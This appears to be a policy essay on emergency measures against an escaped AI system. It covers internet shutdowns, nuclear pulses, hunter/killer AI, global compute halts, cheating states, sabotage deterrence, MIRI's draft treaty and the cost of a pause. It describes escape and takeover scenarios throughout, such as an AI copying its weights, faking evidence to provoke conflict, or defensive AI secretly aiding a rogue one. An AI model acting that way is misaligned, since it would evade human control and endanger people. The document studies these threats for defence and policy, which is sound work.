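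Vermeer doubts that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody could settle the question without setting off a real pulse. The electricity grid is more exposed, but data centres have generators and most of the people around them do not. The attack would look to other nuclear powers exactly like a first strike on them. If the AI survived, the attack would have destroyed the computers and communications people needed to fight it.

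Shutting down the internet is less violent but hard to do. Vermeer looked at three ways:

- Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, using a system called the border gateway protocol. If all the largest carriers withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of those carriers are outside the United States, and other networks might automatically reverse the change.
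- The domain name system translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. An AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- Crews could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. There are more than 1,500 exchanges. Disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

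All three would at best contain the system. People would then have to hunt it down without the internet, while hospitals, banks and industry coped with the same outage.

A partial internet shutdown could still slow an escaped system's spread. Vermeer expects that attacking the biggest junctions would remove the high-capacity routes and leave slower ones. If the system's connection fell from one gigabit to ten megabits a second, copying a terabyte would take nine days instead of 2.2 hours. That would help most in the first hours, before the weights had spread. Chips that fetched their compute licences online would also stop when the licences ran out, so cutting the internet would eventually halt them even if nobody had ordered a halt.

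The third measure is to fight the system with specialised AI. One version, which Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. The other is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the system and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, and one with enough freedom to win might become a threat itself. A kill switch would let people shut down the vermin afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use it.

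A compute halt would work much like digital vermin, by denying the system chips, but without releasing another self-copying program. It is also the kind of measure that Vermeer's conclusions support, since he thinks planning and coordination before a crisis could make better options available. He did not evaluate a standby pause, so his paper gives a reason to study one but does not show whether it would succeed.

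### Whether a cut would favour people

Vermeer thinks a hunter/killer tool might have one decisive advantage over a rogue system, because the defenders could use whole data centres while the rogue system would have to find chips on scattered machines and fight their owners for them. A global compute halt would remove that advantage by switching those data centres off.

Buterin draws the opposite conclusion. He argues in *d/acc* that a tenfold to hundredfold cut in available compute could decide the battle, because AI quality has depended heavily on compute across several generations of the technology, especially early in a new paradigm. That is good evidence about building models, but a finished model that loses most of its chips keeps its skills and runs fewer copies, more slowly. The argument carries over in part, because newer models also give better answers when they use more computation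 on a problem, a shift Buterin mentions elsewhere in the essay.

A crude model helps to show when he would be right. Let *h* be what people can do without AI, *H* the strength of the defenders' AI and *A* the strength of the escaped system, each of the last two in proportion to its compute. If the defenders keep a share *d* of their chips and the system keeps a share *a*, the balance is

*(h + d × H) ÷ (a × A)*

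If *h* is 10, *H* is 100 and *A* is 20, the defenders lead by 5.5 to 1 before the halt. If both sides lose 90 per cent of their chips, the lead grows to 10 to 1, and if both lose 99 per cent, to 55 to 1. An even cut always helps the defenders in this model because it weakens the machines on both sides but doesn't reduce *h*, the work of people such as police, electricians and bank staff.

The result would be different if the cut were uneven, as it probably would be. The defenders' chips sit in registered data centres whose owners obey the law, while the escaped system may have chosen machines that the halt would miss. If the defenders lost 99 per cent of their compute and the system lost half of its own, the defenders' lead would shrink from 5.5:1 to 1.1:1. With these numbers, a 99 per cent cut to the defenders' compute improves their position only if the system loses more than 90 per cent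 of its own.

The result also depends on *h*. If people without AI could contribute nothing useful against a superintelligence, an even cut would leave the balance unchanged. That assumption seems too pessimistic for a confined or recently copied system, which people can disconnect, lock out or cut off from money. It is more plausible for an entrenched system, which would have human helpers who could also work without chips.

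The best argument for Buterin's position is speed, which the model leaves out. People take hours or days to make decisions. Against a system that can plan, write code and attack within minutes, slowing every machine by a factor of ten gives people time to catch up, even if the ratio of forces stays the same. A cut therefore looks more valuable in the first days than during a long hunt for copies, when the defenders' own AI would be useful.

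The defenders might also be unable to trust their own AI. If the escaped system was the strongest model available, their best tools would be weaker models, or related models that may share its faults. A defensive system that secretly helps the escaped one belongs in *A*, and switching it off helps the defenders. They therefore have a much stronger reason to cut compute when they can't tell whether their own systems are trustworthy.

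As a compromise, governments could halt almost all computing but let trusted defenders keep running. If the defenders had all 200,000 chips that remained after a 99 per cent cut, they could run about 2,800 copies of a well-tested model. Licences for individual chips would allow this exemption, but Buterin's all-or-nothing signature would not. Governments could keep his signature and still equip the defenders if, before the crisis, they set aside a stock of chips without the module and put it under joint guard. An escaped system would then have a strong incentive to break into that stock, so the guards would have to assume it would try.

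## States that refuse to join or cheat

An escaped system could keep running in any country whose government refused to halt its chips. The US government could reach about 70 per cent of the world's compute through five companies, but meeting Buterin's target of 90 to 99 per cent depends on how many other governments take part and whether they comply honestly.

### How large a holdout a pause could tolerate

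If the states that join hold a share *s* of the world's compute and cut it by 99 per cent, the share left running is

*1 − 0.99 × s*

If participating states cut their compute by 99 per cent, a 90 per cent cut worldwide requires states with about 91 per cent of the world's compute to join. A single holdout with 15 per cent would limit the worldwide cut to 84 per cent, even if every other state complied fully. A 99 per cent cut worldwide requires every state to join.

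Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The EU has less than 5 per cent, as NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports from an earlier Epoch AI analysis. That leaves roughly 13 per cent for everybody else. The Gulf states' share must be well below that, because Japan, Britain, India and Malaysia are in the same group. With the EU rounded up to 5 per cent, the formula gives these results:

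| Who joins | Share of world compute | Worldwide cut | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 71% | 29% |
| United States and China | 82% | 81% | 19% |
| United States, China and EU | 87% | 86% | 14% |
| Everybody except China | 90% | 89% | 11% |
| Everybody except the EU | 95% | 94% | 6% |
| Everybody | 100% | 99% | 1% |

Even if the United States and China both joined, a pause would miss the 90 per cent target unless about half of the remaining compute was also paused. China might have just enough compute to defeat the target alone, but the estimates are too rough to be sure. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026) reports that Wu Hequan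 of the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts China's share of general computing capacity, which probably includes ordinary servers, at 21 per cent and the American share at 46 per cent. If his figures applied to AI chips, a halt without China would reach only 78 per cent.

China's share may also grow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects China to have 15 per cent of global computing power in 2028 and the United States 80 per cent, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have 15 per cent, Europe about 5 per cent and all other countries outside the United States 11 per cent. Planned sites in those other countries, including several in the Gulf, total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 it projects for Europe. By 2031 the Gulf states might matter to a pause as much as the EU does.

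A chip's location also doesn't determine who can stop it. NDTV reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. Malaysia's government could halt those chips without asking Beijing, and perhaps the cloud company could too.

### Smuggled, hidden and exempt chips

Even if every state joined, a 90 per cent cut would fail if more than about 9 per cent of the world's compute stayed on through cheating, oversight or special treatment. Researchers have measured chip smuggling better than any other part of that margin. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but traders have shipped many there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90 per cent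 range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains outside China, as reported in indictments and press investigations. American prosecutors, for instance, accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Such cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of the trade they represented. The total would be 375,000 if investigators had caught 80 per cent of it and three million if they had caught 10 per cent, before allowing for false allegations or chips that never arrived. Epoch AI's middle guess was 25 per cent.

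The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to support each other somewhat, although both estimates rely heavily on the same kind of press reporting. Customs records also suggest a large trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

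Suppose the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and every state joined and halted 99 per cent of its chips, but all the smuggled ones kept running. Running compute would fall by 96 per cent on the middle estimate of smuggling and by 91 per cent on the highest. Smuggling alone probably wouldn't prevent a 90 per cent cut, but it would prevent a 99 per cent cut. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, and reporters have found dozens of dealers advertising them, so the Chinese government could trace many if it wanted to comply. If it wanted to cheat, it could use them as a reserve, since the Americans don't know where they are.

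A government could also build a data centre in secret. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at one site. Splitting the chips among ten sites makes each site less conspicuous but gives investigators ten chances to find one. If each site had a 20 per cent chance of discovery in a year, investigators would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one in that time, but only a 17 per cent chance in the first month. Hidden clusters are therefore most useful to a cheating state early in a pause, when an escaped system would also be easiest to stop.

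Governments might also exempt their armed forces openly. If every state joined and exempted 5 per cent of its compute, the cut would be 94 per cent. If smuggled chips, at the middle estimate of their number, also stayed on, the cut would be about 91 per cent. If the EU also refused to join, it would fall to roughly 86 per cent.

Deciding what counts as military would also be difficult. The US defence department has designated Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's biggest technology companies, as Chinese military companies (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The American armed forces buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. An exemption for any data centre with military customers could cover much of the compute that a pause is meant to stop.

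### Two versions of the game

Muhammad Amir, in an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. Each government has to slow down while its rival may secretly be carrying on, and Beijing has the further objection that American companies would be ahead when the freeze began. Simple game theory helps show when he is right.

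Suppose that Washington and Beijing each choose to halt or continue, and that a joint halt scores 0 for both. A country that continues alone gains 20 from its lead, and the country that halted loses 20. A runaway AI costs both countries 100, whoever built it. If both governments think the chance of a runaway is 10 per cent when one country continues and 15 per cent when both do, the scores are as follows, with Washington's first:

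| | Beijing halts | Beijing continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington halts** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **Washington continues** | 10, −30 | −15, −15 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Washington and Beijing each score higher by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get −15, although both would have preferred the joint halt.

If the governments come to believe that the chance of a runaway is 30 per cent when one country continues and 40 per cent when both do, the scores change:

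| | Beijing halts | Beijing continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington halts** | 0, 0 | −50, −10 |
| **Washington continues** | −10, −50 | −40, −40 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If a country expects its rival to halt, it now does best by halting too, because its own runaway AI could destroy it. But if it expects the rival to continue, it should still continue. With these numbers, halting is better if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to halt.

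The change comes when a government thinks the chance of a runaway is above 20 per cent, because its expected loss is then larger than the 20 it would gain from a lead. This holds only if the danger is shared. A government that expected a foreign system's escape to harm only other countries would have much less reason to stop its rival, or to believe that its rival wanted to stop.

Fear of falling behind makes agreement harder. Bessent told a Dallas audience that "if we get behind, nothing else matters". If falling behind meant a loss of 60 instead of 20, a government in the stag hunt would need to be 83 per cent sure that its rival would halt before halting itself.

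Governments that expect to catch cheating can also escape the prisoner's dilemma without becoming more afraid of AI. In the first table, if a government that discovers cheating resumes its own development, both governments score −15. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 40 per cent. If that chance is 50 per cent, a government still needs to be 75 per cent sure that its rival will halt before it halts too. If the chance is 80 per cent, it needs to be only 23 per cent sure, because it would probably learn of any cheating in time to respond.

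Amir's conclusion depends on his claim that AI models can't be inspected the way nuclear reactors can. When cheating is unlikely to be discovered, even mild suspicion of it can end a freeze. He prefers restraints that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as keeping humans in control of lethal force and maintaining crisis channels. Those are easier to agree on, but neither would shut down any chips.

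A standby pause has one advantage over a planned freeze, because governments would trigger it only after an alarm had raised their estimate of the danger. The game might change from a prisoner's dilemma while they were building the mechanism to a stag hunt when they needed it. But both governments have to believe the alarm. If the evidence is in an American company's records, Beijing may think the chance of a runaway is still 10 per cent and suspect a trick to stop Chinese development.

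### Keeping states in

The United States and its partners have the most control over states that need foreign chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a state with 10 per cent of the world's compute could buy no more chips while compute elsewhere grew at that rate, its share would fall to about 3 per cent after one year and 1 per cent after two. Cutting off supply would not affect chips already installed, so it would be too slow to enforce a pause that had just begun, but the threat might persuade a state to join beforehand.

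China has less to fear from that threat because it already gets few of the best chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. Washington could offer more chips as a reward for joining, but every chip it sold would make a Chinese refusal more damaging.

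US export licences could increase the share of the world's AI compute that a pause without China would miss. According to Mathur, the US government approved the export of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. Many had not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips these licences covered. If all of them arrived and each matched an H100, China's share would rise from 10 to about 14 per cent, and a halt by every other country could cover only 85 per cent.

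On 16 November 2026 Washington issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to data centres that will give companies based in China or other restricted countries computing power equivalent to more than about 2,500 H100s, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exporters and data centre operators will have to find out who their customers are, and in an emergency their records could help officials locate chips that a Chinese company was using in Malaysia or the Gulf.

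Location tracking and inspections would raise the chance of discovering cheating. But owners can refuse to install tracking software, and inspectors have to know where to look.

Buterin's all-or-nothing signature would change the game more directly by removing the outcomes in which one country halts and the other continues. The countries could then only halt together or continue together, and halting together is better in both tables. A country could cheat only by using chips without the lock, such as older stock or chips it makes itself, so China would have to fit the lock to Huawei's chips as well.

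Sanctions and visa bans are easier to arrange than any of this, but they work slowly. A government that thinks a year of secret progress will give it a decisive lead may accept a year of economic losses.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a harsher threat. They expect that if one state bid aggressively for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, which deters nuclear war because each side can destroy the other after being attacked. A rival could start with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally strike the data centres.

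Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in roughly this situation, since large data centres are vulnerable and both great powers have capable hackers. They want governments to make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke sabotage, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. In the game, sabotage lowers the score for continuing alone. If it succeeded half the time and took 40 off the cheat's score when it did, the score for continuing alone in the first table would fall from 10 to −10.

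Critics doubt that the analogy holds. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody can see from outside when an AI project has come close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack. Either side might therefore attack too early out of fear or too late because it was unsure. An attack might also delay the project only briefly, because its developers could keep copies of the weights and their research elsewhere. The threat of attack gives governments a reason to disperse their data centres or put them underground, which would make them harder to inspect. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could also lead to a war, whatever the attacker's purpose.

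Some of these criticisms apply to a standby pause more than others. The coalition would be trying to stop visible hardware for a year or two, so it would not need to know how close the holdout was to superintelligence. If the holdout were a small state with a few large data centres, destroying their power transformers might be enough. Doing this to China would be reckless, and the United States could hardly expect China's help in hunting an escaped system afterwards. The system might also try to provoke such a conflict by faking evidence that one side was cheating.

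### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (November 2025), is a detailed plan for limiting AI in every country. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of stronger general AI but lets people keep using existing models. They would be the first members of its executive council, which could add others. Each would do much of its own checking, since neither would trust an international body alone.

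The limits on training depend on the total number of calculations in a run:

- above 10^24, the coalition bans the run;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, it must approve and monitor the run;
- below 10^22, no permission is needed.

The ban would cover training runs that are already common. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous system.

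Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 calculations a second each, they would reach the 10^22 threshold in about a week and the 10^24 limit in two years. Two years seems a reasonable margin against a hidden cluster completing a banned run. The size limit is less reassuring for a standby pause, because 16 H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights, so each such cluster could run one slow copy of an escaped system.

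To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspect sites). Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of registering only new chips and waiting for them to outnumber the old ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also consider voluntary registration inadequate, because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips.

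The most disputed part would restrict research, because better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on training alone, and a single invention can weaken it suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would ban work that advances general AI or undermines verification, and would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

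Enforcement would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, states could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage and military force. Scher and colleagues compare such disruption with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements.

Readers raised several objections to the draft. One calculated that 16 H100s running at half speed would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, and proposed allowing about 64. The drafters replied that their limit had to prevent runs of 10^24 calculations, about 500 times smaller than the largest. Another reader objected that a ban on research would slow AI safety work, because researchers learn most from experiments on capable models. That criticism seems stronger, and the draft's main answer is that rushing such work would be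 an irresponsible gamble.

Others doubted that states would join or stay. One critic said regimes like this had often broken down in war games, and another asked why a superpower would permanently give up power to a body it couldn't later overrule. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist and propose building up to the agreement in stages. They expect leaders to sign only after coming to take extinction seriously, when governments would be playing the stag hunt described above.

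The agreement would not stop an escaped system, because it allows existing models to keep running. Scher and colleagues want it in place before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, since controlling inference would take more invasive measures. But a standby pause would need the agreement's chip register and inspectors to deal with cheats, and governments that rejected the ban on training might still accept the register.

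### The 24-day rule

Inspectors have dealt with a suspicious government before. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's declared sites continuously. For undeclared sites that it suspected, the deal set a timetable:

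- the IAEA could ask for access, and had up to 14 days to agree on the arrangements with Iran;
- if they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by a majority of five if necessary;
- Iran then had three days to comply.

Critics in the United States complained that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up the evidence. Defenders answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, so a short delay would not be enough to hide cheating. The majority rule also meant that Iran could not block an inspection even with Russian and Chinese support.

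AI chips leave no such traces. Ten thousand H100s fit into 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which eight or nine large lorries could carry away in a night. Inspectors would still find a building with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but they couldn't tell what the chips had been doing. In 24 days, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^26 calculations, 200 times MIRI's limit. Inspectors enforcing a compute pause would need entry within a day or two, which a government would find hard to accept at a military base.

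Verification of the Iran nuclear deal worked while the agreement lasted, but it could not stop the most powerful party from leaving. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, yet the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. A standby mechanism would face the same risk every time a government changed. It would also take time to negotiate, since the Iran deal required about 20 months of talks after an interim agreement.

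### Equal limits or a race first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its AI hardware, rather than bargain with it as an equal. The plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust. A dominant country could demand inspections and punish refusal, and the United States already has about seven times China's compute.

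In *d/acc*, Buterin objects that this could combine the dangers of a race between rivals with those of centralised power. He would rather do the hard work of agreeing on equal limits. The game supports him on the first danger, because both countries have to continue until one wins, risking a runaway in the meantime. A rival that saw the plan coming would also have more reason to attempt sabotage.

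Racing first has another drawback for a standby pause. If a system escaped during the race, it would probably belong to the leader, and forcing limits on China would not contain it. The United States would have to ask for help from a country it was openly trying to defeat.

Cutting both countries' compute by the same percentage would preserve the American lead, though. After a 99 per cent cut from the shares given earlier, the United States would keep about 144,000 of its 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China 20,000 of its two million, still a ratio of about seven to one. China might reasonably ask for an equal ceiling instead, which would eliminate that lead. Most of the older chips that Buterin's signature could not stop are also American.

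Buterin also concedes that slowing technology down cannot work forever, since whoever cheats most cleverly will get ahead, but the pause he has in mind would last only a year or two. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up after about six months of a purely American halt, while a joint halt by the two countries would probably hold for a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. A joint halt would therefore last long enough for Buterin's pause, but these estimates cover only the building of new models. An escaped system could start using chips in a third country as soon as it had copied itself there.

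## How long a pause would last and what it would cost

Even if every state kept its word, the effect of a halt would fade. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation, so the chips still running could do more every year. Suppose a cut leaves one chip in *k* running, and the computation needed for a model of a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. The remaining chips will match what the full stock could do on the day of the halt after

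*t = ln(k) ÷ ln(r)* years

If *r* is 3, better algorithms offset a tenfold (90 per cent) cut in 2.1 years and a hundredfold (99 per cent) cut in 4.2 years. If *r* is 6, the cuts last 1.3 and 2.6 years. The deeper cut always lasts twice as long, because a hundredfold gain is two tenfold gains in a row.

Buterin's rule of thumb about supercomputers and laptops implied a factor of ten, but that included gains from both faster chips and better software. If a halt covered new chips, only the software gains would continue. Faster chips probably account for the smaller share, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year.

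### How fast algorithms improve

The standard estimate of *r* is 3, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues calculated in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6. Ho's own best guess has since risen to 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. He admits in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his guess might change from day to day.

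MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16× or 60× per year for recent models depending on the averaging method, with a best estimate of about 20×. The lowest figures come from attempts to isolate the effect of algorithms. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives 1.6× when the training data and model size stay fixed.

| Yearly gain (*r*) | 90% cut offset after | 99% cut offset after |
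|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The range is this wide because the data are poor. A common method is to pick a level of ability and measure how fast the computation needed to reach it fell from one model to the next. There are few models at each level, and developers often don't publish how much computation they used. Ho notes that the method has produced gains as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

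Some of the measured gain also comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. Distillation would help a developer reproduce today's best model on fewer chips, but not build a better one. The formula estimates only when the remaining chips could reproduce today's best model, so the faster catch-up figures may be the right ones to use.

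### Why the cut might last longer

The formula assumes that research continues at its old speed, which is doubtful when most of the chips are off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

Some improvements also work much better on large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small model and measured how much efficiency it lost. Adding other estimates from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or less than about 1.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Much of the difference came from two changes that help more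 as models grow: the switch to the transformer design, and a better balance between model size and training data. If the larger gains depend on ever larger training runs, a pause would remove much of the progress that *r* measures. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments were tiny and the conclusion extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude.

Past progress also relied on growing research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, efficiency and effort both triple every year, which implies that doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. During a pause, effort would at best stay level. If the relationship between research and efficiency held, efficiency would roughly double in the first year instead of tripling, and a tenfold gain would take about eight years instead of two. With Ho's figure of tenfold efficiency growth a year, each doubling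 of research raises efficiency more, and the tenfold gain would take nearly two years instead of one.

### Why it might not

Researchers can make substantial algorithmic progress with few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s, or of the total computation that trained GPT-2, would still have allowed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no computation to test. These estimates cover only published experiments, not the failed attempts that preceded them, and the requirements are rising. Barnett expects the typical improvement to need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But if a 99 per cent cut left 200,000 H100-equivalents running, 200 such projects could still run at once.

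AI agents could also do some of the research. At the earlier rate of 144 agents for every 72 chips, 200,000 chips could run about 400,000 agents. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model ability has made AI research about 9 per cent more productive. That gain has been rising, and at about 15 per cent, progress would accelerate without any more people or chips. If agents doubled the speed of progress, an *r* of 3 would become 9 and the cut would last half as long.

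Buterin's one to two years is therefore a reasonable guess for a 90 per cent cut, though the pause could be much shorter or longer. The obvious way to make it last longer is to restrict AI research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research, which Buterin's proposal does not include, to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### What people could do with the time

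In *d/acc* Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. He would use the pause to build defences against each. The defences against hacking are software with mathematical proofs of correctness, stronger isolation between programs and more secure chips. Those against disease are early detection, cleaner indoor air and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities could make.

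MIRI would use a short pause mainly to prepare a longer one, with inspectors, treaties and rules for what stays legal. The longer pause would give scientists time to understand AI systems and everyone else time to adapt to lost jobs and new weapons.

Much of this work has a clear end point. Companies can patch known flaws, replace stolen credentials and install air filters, and governments can register chips. But nobody knows how long it would take to work out how to build a powerful AI that reliably does what its developers intend, and a pause could easily end before anyone did.

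Buterin gives no example to support his hundred-to-one claim for "wartime mode". The Covid-19 vaccines are a good test. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine less than eleven months later, in December. A new vaccine usually took about ten years, and the previous record, for mumps, was about four. By those measures, vaccine development in wartime mode was between four and eleven times as fast.

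The vaccine makers also had advantages that a pause would not provide. They drew on decades of research into messenger RNA and earlier coronaviruses. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, and companies overlapped trial stages that usually run in sequence. Researchers could measure success unambiguously by counting infections, but AI safety has no comparable measure. Vaccine researchers also got almost everything they asked for, whereas a compute cut would take away most of the chips that safety researchers use for experiments.

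Some institutions learn slowly even in an emergency. Buterin himself complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

His figure is more believable for work that people already know how to do but neglect. A company that has ignored a security flaw for five years can often fix it in a day. A year-long pause might therefore do far more for computer security than for the science of controlling AI.

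### What it would cost

There is no reliable estimate of the total cost, but the number of chips allows a rough one. At $2 an hour, the rate used earlier for an escaped system's rent, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would earn about $280 billion a year. A 90 per cent cut would remove about $250 billion of that, or nearly $5 billion a week. Newer chips rent for less per unit of performance and some chips sit idle, which lowers the estimate, but the stock has also grown. If it grew 2.3-fold during 2026, the cost would more than double.

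That growth would mean about 21 million more H100-equivalents in one year. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, they would cost about $650 billion, or about $500 billion if each dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. This is a rough guess at 2026 capital spending on chips, and it excludes buildings and power. A pause would leave almost all of that equipment idle while the loans that paid for it still had to be repaid. If computing power per dollar kept rising 1.3-fold a year, a stored chip would also lose about 40 per cent of its resale value over a two-year pause.

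Rent is a poor measure of what the chips are worth to the people who use them. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied benefits well above the chatbot companies' revenue.

Businesses seem to have less to lose so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If the world economy, worth roughly $120 trillion a year, gained that much and then lost it in a pause, the loss would be about $1 trillion a year.

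American companies would lose the most revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho that appears on Ho's Epoch AI staff page. That would make a joint pause look cheaper to Beijing than to Washington.

The cost would also depend on how the chips were stopped. Cutting off a whole building would also stop its ordinary servers, which may handle bank payments, email or medical records. A lock in the AI chips would leave those servers running, but AI chips are also used to detect card fraud, rank search results, forecast the weather and simulate molecules for drug research. MIRI expects such narrow uses to continue under a long moratorium, whereas Buterin's uniform signature could not exempt them.

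Companies could reduce the damage by preparing. ITPro reports advice that they list every process that relies on an AI model and avoid depending on one supplier. A second supplier would not help in a global halt, so hospitals and payment systems would have to fall back on staff or conventional software.

Nobody has measured what it would cost to lose all of these services at once. Average revenue or output figures leave out the damage from a sudden stop, such as unpaid loans, failed deliveries and delayed treatment. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much the labs spend on running AI for their own research. They cite one attempt to measure how well researchers could make up for missing experimental chips, but it was inconclusive. Without those figures, the length and cost of a pause can't be determined precisely.

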